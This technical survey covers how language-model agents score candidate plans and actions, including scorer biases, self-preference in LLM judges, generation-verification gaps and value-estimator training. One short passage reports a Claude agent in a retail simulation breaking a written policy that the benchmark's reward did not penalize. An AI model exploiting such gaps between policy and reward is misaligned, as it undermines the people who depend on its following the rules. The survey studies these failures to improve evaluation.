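Mao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to spot false verdicts, but it did not carry over to new environments. The classifier reads the text of a simulated attempt and estimates whether the attempt would really succeed. After training on 13,248 WebShop attempts, it was right about 82% of the time on new ones. In ALFWorld it was right 87.5% of the time, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real successes and on real failures) was only 49.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Together, these figures imply that it gave nearly every attempt the same verdict, which was usually correct because most attempts had the same outcome. It also scored 50% in two text games, ScienceWorld and TextWorld. A classifier trained on 2,048 attempts from ALFWorld itself reached 66%.

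The transferred classifier still helped to decide which ALFWorld attempts to check. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, so correcting a verdict matters most when the eight have mixed results. A selection rule that used the WebShop classifier was about as good at finding useful corrections as one that used the local classifier (0.419 and 0.417 on the paper's measure, against 0.233 for random selection). The rule worked because it identified the groups with mixed results, even though what the classifier had learned about shopping errors did not carry over to ALFWorld.

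### Plans that sound usual

The usual way to set up a software project is to install the packages listed in its configuration files. In 10 of the 40 projects that Kovrigin and colleagues examined, this plan failed because the code also used packages that those files didn't list. A scorer that rates plans by how closely they resemble typical ones would still rate the usual plan above the less common plan of first searching the code for unlisted packages.

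A scorer that does not know the environment can also be biased against good plans. GPT-4, for example, rejected nearly every good plan in Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with the familiar names replaced. Its judgments in the original had depended partly on those names.

Six and colleagues tested how much names matter to a language model that has to work out an environment's rules. When they replaced the meaningful names of environments and objects with uninformative labels, the agent's reward fell in the grid environments. The model was building a simulator, not scoring plans, but a scorer that has to predict results relies on the same kind of prior knowledge. The loss might be larger in a new environment, because even without the names, the model's output mentioned MiniGrid, the software library behind these grids, in 48 of 50 runs.

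In the block-stacking environment, renaming the classes in the program code had no detectable effect, but replacing the task description with a neutral sentence cut the share of exactly correct programs from 36% to 10%. The 10% figure is based on only ten programs.

An earlier method, which had access to the environment's hidden state during training, lost less performance when the names were removed, and in some environments it did better without them. Six and colleagues suggest that a name can encourage a wrong assumption, so removing it can help, but with ten runs per environment the improvement could be due to chance.

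### Good-looking next steps

Suppose an agent's goal is just behind a locked door and the key is at the far end of the room. Walking to the door brings the agent closer to the goal, while fetching the key takes it further away. A scorer that rates each step by apparent progress will send the agent to the door, where it will be stuck without the key.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that an agent that always takes the step with the highest immediate score can do arbitrarily badly over a long task. If that step leads to a reward of 1 and a lower-scoring step leads to a reward of M one step later, the agent loses M − 1, and M can be arbitrarily large. Looking one step further ahead is enough to solve some environments in which every rule based on immediate scores fails. The result applies to scores that leave out later consequences. Choosing the step with the highest true Q-value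 is optimal because a Q-value already includes those consequences.

Reasoning models write out long chains of possible moves. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models take later consequences into account, using a board game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 grid. The researchers collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. They then fitted formulas that predict the model's chosen move from its tree. All the formulas use the same function h, which rates a position by patterns such as three pieces in a row.

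- The short-sighted formula applies h to the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree.
- The full-tree formula applies h at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available.

The short-sighted formula predicted the moves better for every model analysed. On turns where exactly one formula was right, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. In a fitted mixture of the two, the weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model. Earlier work on human players of this game found the opposite.

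The trees are incomplete, since a trace might consider only one of the opponent's possible replies, and this alone could make predictions based on them poor. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Chen, Li and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points, so the models barely used the deeper analysis they had written.

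The prompt contained the rules of the game, so ignorance of the environment can't fully explain the habit of relying on near positions, though it may make it worse. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that the habit could be a sensible response to uncertainty, because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. They studied only one game and had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5, which show only summaries of their reasoning. Choosing a move also differs somewhat from scoring a finished plan. But if a scorer has the same habit, it will consistently score the door above the key, and repeating the scoring won't correct the error.

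### Steps that cannot be undone

A failed action often wastes only one step, as when the agent tries to lift the box with a full hand, but buying something in WebShop ends the task. One of Mao and colleagues' agents had to buy workout shorts in grey navy, size 30. It opened the right product, clicked the colour twice and bought the shorts without choosing a size. The missing click is a small difference in the plan's wording, but a scorer that overlooks it will badly misjudge the plan's value, because the agent can't correct the mistake after buying.

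A scorer that treats lava as ordinary floor makes a systematic error. The route through the lava is shorter than the route through the gap, so the scorer rates it higher every time.

Records of past attempts don't necessarily reveal the danger. Six and colleagues showed a language model the actions and observations from the lava grid without a description, rewards or any sign of when an episode had ended. The model worked out what the actions did but never identified the lava as a hazard. It had little chance of doing so, because nothing it saw marked any attempt as a failure. When the model received the task description and chose actions directly, it won none of its episodes in the lava grid, even with a full view of the grid. The lava may not explain those losses, because the model also won none in a grid with a locked door and no lava. It may have been bad at finding its way.

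### High scores for mediocre plans

Overconfidence is the most visible of these errors and often the least harmful to ranking. Kaddour and colleagues found that, before any code existed, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average success estimate of 99% to coding tasks that it completed 22% of the time. Across all three models and every way of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

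Asking a different model doesn't necessarily help. Before execution, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If their errors were independent, the models would have disagreed far more often.

If the scorer overrates every plan by the same amount, best-of-N still picks the same plan, though the inflated scores can make a stopping rule end the search too early. Plans become harder to rank when their scores bunch together at the top of the scale. If every plan gets 99%, the program has to choose at random. The results then look noisy, but scoring the plans again doesn't help because they all get 99% again.

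The inflation can also be uneven, which biases the scores towards plans that look tidy. One task in the same experiments was to make a search on OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an extra identifier for each book. The proposed change was a single plausible line that added the identifier to the fields the search fetches, and a reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. However, another function dropped the new field before sending the response. A reviewer told to look for problems found that function and lowered the estimate to 25%, and the change did fail.

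Uniformly inflated estimates are easy to correct when real outcomes are available. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit known results cut the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01, but did not change the order of the estimates.

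## Does it matter that the candidates are the model's own?

The errors described so far would occur no matter who wrote the plans. In many agents, the same model writes and scores the plans, which can make the scores less reliable. The model may miss the mistakes it made when writing, the plans may be too similar to rank well, or the model may favor plans it wrote itself.

Shared error means that the same mistake leads a model to write a bad plan and then approve it. For example, a model that has not learned the carrying rule writes an impossible plan and then accepts it.

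In a narrow field, one model's plans are so alike that a scorer has little to choose between. The earlier scorer's noise varies as much as plan quality does. If quality varied half as much and the noise stayed the same, pairwise accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%, even though the scorer has no bias. The gain from choosing among ten plans would fall from 1.09 to 0.34, measured in the original standard deviations of quality.

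Self-preference is a tendency to favour text because it resembles the model's own, whatever its merits.

Any of these would leave a model gaining little from choosing among its own plans, so researchers can't tell the cause from a poor result alone. To find it, they could have models A and B write plans for the same tasks and then run every plan. Comparing the oracle with random choice in each pool would show how much a model could gain by choosing well, without involving a scorer. Model A would then score its own failed plans and B's failed plans for the same tasks. If it accepted its own more often, B could reword A's plans without changing any action, and A could score them again. Rewording should weaken a preference for familiar wording but wouldn't correct a mistake about the carrying rule. The published experiments each cover part of this design, mostly with answers to questions instead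 of plans.

### How much is self-preference?

A judge that often prefers its own answers may do so because they are better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give it.

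Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identify a further problem. A judge's inferior answers come mostly from questions it finds hard, and on those questions it might vote for anyone's inferior answer. Their control has the judge compare a better answer with its own inferior one, and then with an equally inferior one from another model:

self-preference = P(votes for its own inferior answer) − P(votes for the other model's inferior answer)

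On AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets. Controlling for how models judged other models' inferior answers removed, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

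On AlpacaEval, the remaining bias was zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. It was 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. These are all old models, so the trend with size may not extend to current ones.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part they removed to the judge's uncertainty. But their control also removes the effect of any mistake the two models share, because a judge that makes the same mistake would favour both wrong answers. Models often share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 89.6% is therefore good evidence that authorship matters little, but it doesn't show how much shared mistakes matter.

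Where the text appears can make a larger difference. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own unfinished output or in outside text, such as a user's message. Models often corrected the outside error and missed their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and that appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the knowledge to find the error. A program that sends a finished plan back in a fresh prompt presents it as outside text, which should avoid most of this problem.

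### Mistakes that other models share

Using a second model as the scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. With three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models did so considerably more often, and one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. It was also higher for more accurate models, so finding an independent scorer may get harder as models improve.

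In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably account for some of the vote's shortfall. A model from another developer is more likely to catch a mistake in a plan than one from the proposing model's developer, but no model is likely to have learned a rule that appears in no model's training data.

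### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap measures how much a model gains from choosing among its own outputs. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it as

gap = expected quality of the output the model selects from N of its own − expected quality of a single output

A gap of zero can come from shared error, a narrow field, self-preference or plain inability to judge.

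The main early measurements come from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They drew 128 answers per question from a model, had the same model score each one, and measured how much more accurate the answers it kept were than the full set. They also calculated a relative gap, which divides this improvement by the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 percentage points and the relative gap is 25%, because accuracy could have risen by 40 points.

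On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly any scoring method. Under the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute, though the absolute gap did not. On small sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters improved, but their gains were large. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles on a single draw and about 26% after selection. The smaller models couldn't reliably check sudoku solutions, even though checking them is easy in theory.

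In *Mind the Gap*, the gap on trivia questions was below one point at every model size. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points from checking its own answers, presumably because recognising the right answer took the same fact as producing it. By contrast, *The Future of Facts* found that models trained on invented facts could verify a fact before they could state it. This may be because the researchers supplied the wrong answers in that test, while the models in *Mind the Gap* had to reject their own wrong answers, to which they had assigned the highest probability. Knowing what a button does on an unfamiliar website is much like knowing a piece of trivia, so a model may gain little from checking its own plans there.

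*The Future of Facts* also found that a model can learn a new fact without unlearning the old one. After further training changed the answer to a question, models gave only the new answer but accepted both answers when asked whether each was correct. An agent that has learned a website's new layout could write a correct plan and still approve one based on the old layout.

Later work complicates the trend with size. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check solutions on nine tasks. They measured how much accuracy improves when a program keeps generating solutions until the checker accepts one, calculated as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share correct before checking. Models gained least from checking their own work, and the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing, probably because they already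 check themselves while solving, so the mistakes that remain are ones their own checking has missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Lu and colleagues recommend using a checker from a different model family than the solver. They found that models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions and slightly fewer from other families, and that false acceptance rose with the similarity between two models' solutions. However, these averages hold the checker fixed and vary the solver. A strong model checking its own solutions sees a strong model's mistakes, while the other families include many weak solvers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that stronger models' mistakes are harder for checkers in general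 to detect. With GPT-4o as the checker, the smaller Gemma2-9B closed about three quarters of its gap with Gemma2-27B. Part of the apparent benefit of checking another family may therefore come from checking weaker solvers. These averages also don't directly show which scorer suits a fixed proposer, which is what an agent's designer usually needs to know.

The gap can grow with a better checking method or with training. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different checks, Qwen2-72B's gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 for each check alone. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to check their own solutions also got better at checking another model's. This suggests that much of what they had lacked was general skill at checking.

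A gap also exists in tasks with no answer key. Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models choose among their own short stories by comparing every pair, and used GPT-5.2 to judge the results. Even with two candidates, the chosen story beat a single sampled story more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. GPT-5.2's preferences may resemble Qwen3's, but human readers' choices supported the result. After the smaller model trained on preferences from a frozen copy of itself, readers favoured its stories over the original model's 70.5% of the time.

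### A coding agent that compares its own attempts

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) used a coding agent's own preferences to improve its training. In ordinary reinforcement learning for coding, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The agent makes eight attempts at each task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all eight fail, it learns nothing, even if it found the faulty file in one attempt and searched in the wrong place in another.

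Their method, behavioural self-rewarding, has the model compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task and say which made more useful progress, and by how much. A program fits a Bradley–Terry score to these preferences, ignores small differences and converts the rest into an adjustment r between −0.15 and 0.15:

reward = test result + r

The limit ensures that even the most persuasive failure gets a much lower reward than a success. The table shows the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified.

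| Model and training steps | Tests only | Tests and own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Random adjustments within the same limits gave the 14-billion-parameter model 30.9%, so the content of the preferences mattered. The comparisons added about 20% to its training time, but the agent trained for 270 steps with them beat the one trained for 400 steps without them. Results on two other benchmarks also improved in every setting. The gain for the larger model is uncertain because repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points, which doesn't include differences between training runs.

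Unlike a plan scorer, the judge was shown what happened after each action and a reference solution that the agent did not have while working. The reference could expose a mistaken assumption that the agent and judge would otherwise share. Wu and colleagues checked the judge against another model, Kimi K2.5, and found moderate agreement (an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect), which declined somewhat late in training. They did not train an agent on Kimi's preferences, so the experiment shows that a model's comparisons of its own attempts can be useful, but not whether another model's would have been better.

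### A fixed judge and a changing agent

If stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect, a judge should become less reliable as the agent it judges improves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this with 35 versions of a coding agent that used the same simple software with different models or settings. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each problem and the proposed code change but saw no test results, so they had to predict whether the change would work, as a plan scorer does.

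As judges, GPT-5 mini and Gemini each accepted a median of 66% of failed changes, and GPT-6 Sol accepted a median of 40%. The share varied widely between agents. Gemini, for example, accepted 7.5% of one agent's failures and 95% of another's. Li then compared failures on the same problem, so that differences in difficulty could not explain the result. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' acceptance of its failures was 0.76 to 0.87. In a follow-up on the same problems with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, the correlation averaged 0.94.

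Some of these "failures" could be good code that the tests wrongly rejected. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of them alongside the maintainers' solution, and it disputed the test result for 23% of those that most judges had accepted. The rate was no higher for strong agents than for weak ones, so faulty tests don't seem to explain the pattern.

Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful changes, but this rise was smaller than the one for failed changes, so they became worse at telling good code from bad. This matters for best-of-N as well as for comparing versions. After one update to an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured success rate fell by 0.4 points, while two judges' estimates of it rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points. Correcting the judges' estimates with error rates from the previous version raised the average error in such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

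A judge can also be biased against the better agent. In simulated retail customer service, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse on the benchmark. Claude often sent a message and used a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the benchmark's reward did not penalize.

In Li's analysis of web agents, the agent's capability mattered more than whether the judge and agent came from the same model family. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Nearly all the other same-family differences were too small to distinguish from zero. All 15 evaluators were more lenient than average with failures from Claude, the strongest agent, and stricter with those from Llama, the weakest.

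### Candidates that the score has already selected

Sometimes the score helps produce the candidates as well as choose among them. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* studies this case in visual planners, not language models. The planner predicts where a sequence of actions will lead and scores the sequence by how closely the predicted result resembles an image of the goal. It draws 64 sequences, keeps the eight with the best scores, draws 64 more like them, and repeats this for five rounds. The researchers ran the candidates in a simulator and measured the normalised regret of the top-scored one, where 1 is as bad as a random choice and 0 is perfect.

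| Task (JEPA-WM planner) | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (steer a ball through a maze) | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Push-T (push a block into place) | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Wall (reach a room through a door) | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| MetaWorld (move a robot arm past a wall) | 0.34 | 0.94 |

On the first three tasks, the score was less accurate at ranking the planner's own final candidates than at ranking any other set tested, including recorded actions and simple scripted ones, though on Wall it was barely less accurate in the last round than in the first. Repeated selection leaves candidates that all score well and differ mostly in ways the score doesn't capture. Similarly, in the example where noise varies as much as quality, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all candidates but only 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth, whose scores are close together even though their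 quality still varies widely. This loss of ranking accuracy is in addition to the overestimation that comes from picking the highest score.

After this small search, the top-scored candidate still usually beat a random one from the last round. In PointMaze it succeeded 56.2% of the time, compared with 34.0% for a random candidate. After a much larger search, with 30 rounds of 300 candidates, the top-scored candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time and a random one 76.9%. The larger search produced better candidates overall, but choosing among them by score no longer helped.

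Similar effects occur with language models. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments among a model's own answers and found that later rounds generally added less accuracy, which they attribute to surviving answers benefiting from the judge's errors. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story writer against a judge with a fixed list of criteria, its reward kept rising but its stories did not consistently improve. A score is a weaker guide to the final choice when the plans have already survived a tree search or repeated self-correction, because they are more like the answers in a tournament's last round. Ten independently sampled plans are more like those in the first round, since the score played no part in producing them.

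The remedy depends on why the score is wrong. When the researchers scored the visual planner's candidates by their real results instead of its predicted ones, regret in PointMaze fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error there came from bad predictions. In Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because resemblance to the goal image was a poor measure of success. They also trained a new scorer for each task. Both ranked a fixed set of candidates better than the original score did, but neither raised the planner's success rate.

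## How is a value estimator trained?

A value estimator usually starts as an ordinary language model. Researchers collect agents' attempts at tasks in the environment, label the steps with numbers or preferences, and adjust the model until its scores fit the labels. The labels can supply knowledge of the environment that a direct scorer lacks. If agents keep failing to lift the box while holding something else, the estimator can learn to give that action a low score, even if nobody has written down the rule that lifting requires an empty hand.

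### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to collect is the final result of an attempt, copied to each of its steps. Good steps in failed attempts get low labels this way, but the labels are right on average. In the locked-door example, the impossible and good plans share their first 18 steps, so "unlock the door" gets a label of 0 in one record and 0.82 in the other. For an agent that follows each plan half the time, the Q-value of unlocking the door is 0.41, the average of the two labels. Individual labels are very noisy, so this method needs many attempts.

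The final result may itself be a language model's judgment. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained an estimator for an agent that operates Android phones, using rewards from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged whether each task was complete. If such a judge makes the same mistake every time, the estimator will learn it.

Repeated continuations give less noisy labels. The program restores the environment to the point just after an action, lets the agent finish the task several times, and counts the successes. Suppose an agent has two candidate actions, A and B, and the program runs five continuations of each. Four succeed after A and one after B, so the estimated values are 0.8 and 0.2. Each has a standard error of

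√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5) ≈ 0.18

The difference of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.25, so A is probably better, but A's true value could easily be 0.65 or 0.95. Reducing the standard error of each estimate to 0.05 would take 64 continuations per action.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call these success rates soft labels in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so A and B would both get 1. More continuations make a weak action more likely to get a 1. With 16, an action that leads to success only 20% of the time gets a 1 in 97% of cases. Pan and colleagues also report that labels from continuations are least accurate for early steps, where the outcome is most uncertain.

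A tree search uses continuations more efficiently because the result of each one updates the value estimate for every step on the path that led to it. However, the search returns most often to promising branches, so its averages can overstate how well an agent would do without a search.

Expert demonstrations can replace rewards. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes InversePRM, a method in which the estimator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own. The agent then trains to get high scores from the estimator. In ALFWorld, this raised the agent's success rate from 64.9% to 82.8% in one round and 86.6% in two, compared with 91.0% for the expert. Simply imitating the same 10,000 demonstrations gave 63.4%. The estimator treats the agent's steps as bad examples even when they are as good as the expert's, so its score partly measures resemblance to the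 expert. The planning system SayCanPay also learned its scores from expert plans.

The last source is good attempts that a language model has altered so that they should fail. ARMAP, a method for training reward models, uses these as its bad examples. This avoids waiting for an agent to fail, but nobody checks that the altered attempts would fail. For example, a model might delete "put the key down" from the good plan, which makes the plan fail only if the carrying rule holds. The estimator may also learn to recognise signs of the alteration, such as odd wording, which wouldn't help it judge real plans.

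### Four training objectives

The simplest objective is regression on the observed return. Training reduces

loss = ½ (Q(s, a) − G)²

where Q(s, a) is the estimator's score for an action and G is the reward that the attempt eventually earned. If the same action leads to four rewards of 1 and one of 0, the score with the lowest total loss is 0.8. The estimator can also pool results from similar situations, so it doesn't need to see exactly the same one twice. Its output is an expected reward, so in WebShop, which gives partial credit, a score of 0.6 could mean a 60% chance of a perfect purchase or a certain purchase that meets most of the request.

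Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the final reward. It compares the score of an action with the estimator's own value for the situation that follows:

loss = (Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose the estimator gives 0.5 to clicking a search result and 0.8 to the page that opens. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, training moves the 0.5 towards 0.8. The method needs no extra continuations and can learn from stored attempts. A γ below 1 lowers the output for distant successes, so the output is no longer a probability of success. With γ = 0.9, for example, a certain success five steps away has a value of 0.59.

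The estimator risks training on its own errors, and Bai and colleagues describe the method as unstable in large models. They kept the large model fixed and trained a small network on its internal representations, but first they had to fine-tune those representations to pick up the effects of actions. In preliminary tests, the open model LLaVA-1.5 could answer questions about a phone's screen but often misjudged whether a click would open a new page. Newer estimators of this kind are also becoming faster. *VETTA* (2026), for example, substantially reduces computing time by keeping only the early layers of its critic.

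A pairwise objective needs only to know which of two actions is better:

loss = −log σ(R(good) − R(bad))

where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the good action scores 1.2 and the bad one 0.2, σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a pairwise score is not a probability of success. The 0.73 is the estimated probability that the first action is the better of the two, and both may still be nearly hopeless.

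Finally, the estimator can learn to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an action will lead to success. The loss is −log p(correct answer). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36 when the action succeeds and 1.20 when it fails. This resembles P(True) in direct scoring, except that the environment supplies the right answers during training. The probability of "yes" can be read as a chance of success only if the training data contain successes and failures in realistic proportions. If half of the training examples are successes but the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of about 0.2.

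### A worked system from 2024

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) combined tree search with pairwise training in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*. Their system shows each stage of the process clearly, though its models are long out of date. They tested it on WebShop and on HotPotQA, where an agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia.

The small model Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, explored each training task in a tree search of up to 30 rounds. In each round, the program moves down the tree from the start by choosing the branch with the highest value of

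V(s) + √(η ln N(parent) / N(s))

where V is the average reward found through that branch, N counts visits, and η is 2. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. If the parent has ten visits, a branch with four visits and an average reward of 0.5 gets 1.57, while a branch with one visit and an average of 0.3 gets 2.45. The program therefore explores the second branch. At the end of the path, Phi-3-mini proposes five actions, and the program carries them out and lets the agent continue to the end of the task. Each result updates the states on its path:

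V ← (V × (N − 1) + reward) / N

The search stops early if it finds a perfect reward of 1. When the search ends, the program takes the best attempt in the tree and, at each step, pairs the chosen action with the lowest-valued alternative.

Zhai and colleagues used these pairs to train Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used the pairwise loss from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which defines a score by comparing a model before and after training:

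score(a) = β log(π_trained(a | h) / π_reference(a | h))

Here h is the task and the history so far, π is the probability that each version of the model gives to the action's text, and β is 0.1. The paper's formula for this score instead uses the trained model's probability for the preferred action and the reference model's probability for the dispreferred one, even in the version that Zhai and colleagues published in 2025. This is almost certainly a misprint, because an agent scoring one action doesn't know which action is preferred. The version above agrees with both the paper's training loss and the standard formula.

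The score measures how much training raised an action's probability. If the probability of a careful search query rose from 0.01 to 0.02, its score is 0.1 × log(0.02/0.01) = 0.07. If the probability of a common but careless query fell from 0.40 to 0.30, its score is 0.1 × log(0.30/0.40) = −0.03. The careful query scores higher, although the trained model is still 15 times less likely to write it.

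In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, the full reward also includes a term that depends only on h. This term cancels when the loss compares two actions from the same point. The scores can therefore rank the actions an agent could take now, but they can't show whether the agent is likely to succeed. They are also unsuitable for comparing unfinished plans that have reached different situations.

At each step of a task, the agent proposes five actions and carries out the one with the highest score. In one WebShop task, it had to buy black, anti-slip women's sandals for under $50. Without the estimator, GPT-4o-mini emphasised colour and price in its search, opened a product that was not for women, and failed to go back. With the estimator, it searched for women's anti-slip sandals and picked the colour later.

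The table shows the average reward on 100 test tasks from each environment. Phi-3-mini's attempts supplied the training data for every row.

| Agent | WebShop alone | WebShop with estimator | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

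The gain for Phi-3-mini on WebShop is large. Fine-tuning the agent on data from the tree search gave at most 0.53, and choosing the best of five complete attempts by their true rewards gave only 0.50. The estimator could beat that oracle because it was applied at every step, which could produce attempts that were not among the five. On HotPotQA the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.34.

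The gains for the other agents are smaller, and with 100 tasks, GPT-4-turbo's rise from 0.58 to 0.64 could be partly chance. Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to training the estimator on Phi-3-mini's actions, so other agents' candidate actions differ from its training data. A better agent also proposes fewer bad actions for an estimator to reject. With an estimator trained on its own attempts, GPT-4o-mini earned a reward of 0.46 on HotPotQA instead of 0.44, a difference of only two questions.

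On held-out pairs, the estimator scored the right action higher in 83% of cases on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA. Each pair compares an action from the best attempt with the worst alternative, so accuracy may be lower on two typical candidates. HotPotQA is harder to learn from because its rewards are only 0 or 1 and the search stops at the first success, which leaves little evidence about the alternatives. For pairs from Llama-3.1-8B, the paper first reports a slight fall in accuracy but later reports higher accuracy than on Phi-3-mini's own pairs. The rewards in the table are therefore better evidence that the estimator works with other agents.

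Estimators trained on pairs of individual actions did better than those trained on pairs of whole attempts. With five candidates on WebShop, the former reached 0.61 and the latter 0.50. Increasing the candidates from five to seven added little in either case. On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 pairs from about 250 questions were enough for a clear improvement.

The experiments don't test having the agent score the same five actions itself, so they don't show whether training beats direct scoring. The closest comparison is a prompt that has the agent review and criticise its past steps. On HotPotQA, this prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's performance from 0.31 to 0.39. The estimator trained on GPT-4o-mini's own attempts raised it to 0.46, and the two together raised it to 0.48. The same prompt lowered Phi-3-mini's performance from 0.20 to 0.15.

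### Two methods called AgentPRM

Two later methods share the name AgentPRM (agent process reward model). Both predict a value for each action instead of learning only from preferences, but they get their labels differently.

Choudhury's version, from February 2025, has the agent attempt the same ALFWorld tasks many times. The label for an action is the average return of all the attempts that took it after the same history. This requires restarting tasks but not restoring them halfway through. On the other hand, long histories seldom repeat exactly, so many later steps get their label from a single attempt. The loss extends the one for "yes" and "no" answers to fractional labels:

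loss = −[y log Q + (1 − y) log(1 − Q)]

For a label y of 0.8, the loss is lowest when Q is also 0.8. Choudhury also tried a pairwise loss, which performed about as well despite having less data, since it could use only situations that the agent had visited more than once.

The agent and estimator are both based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each round trains the estimator on 10,000 new attempts, then trains the agent to choose actions that the estimator scores highly. The estimator can also pick the best of 16 proposed actions at each step. The table shows success rates on 134 held-out games.

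| Agent | One proposed action | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

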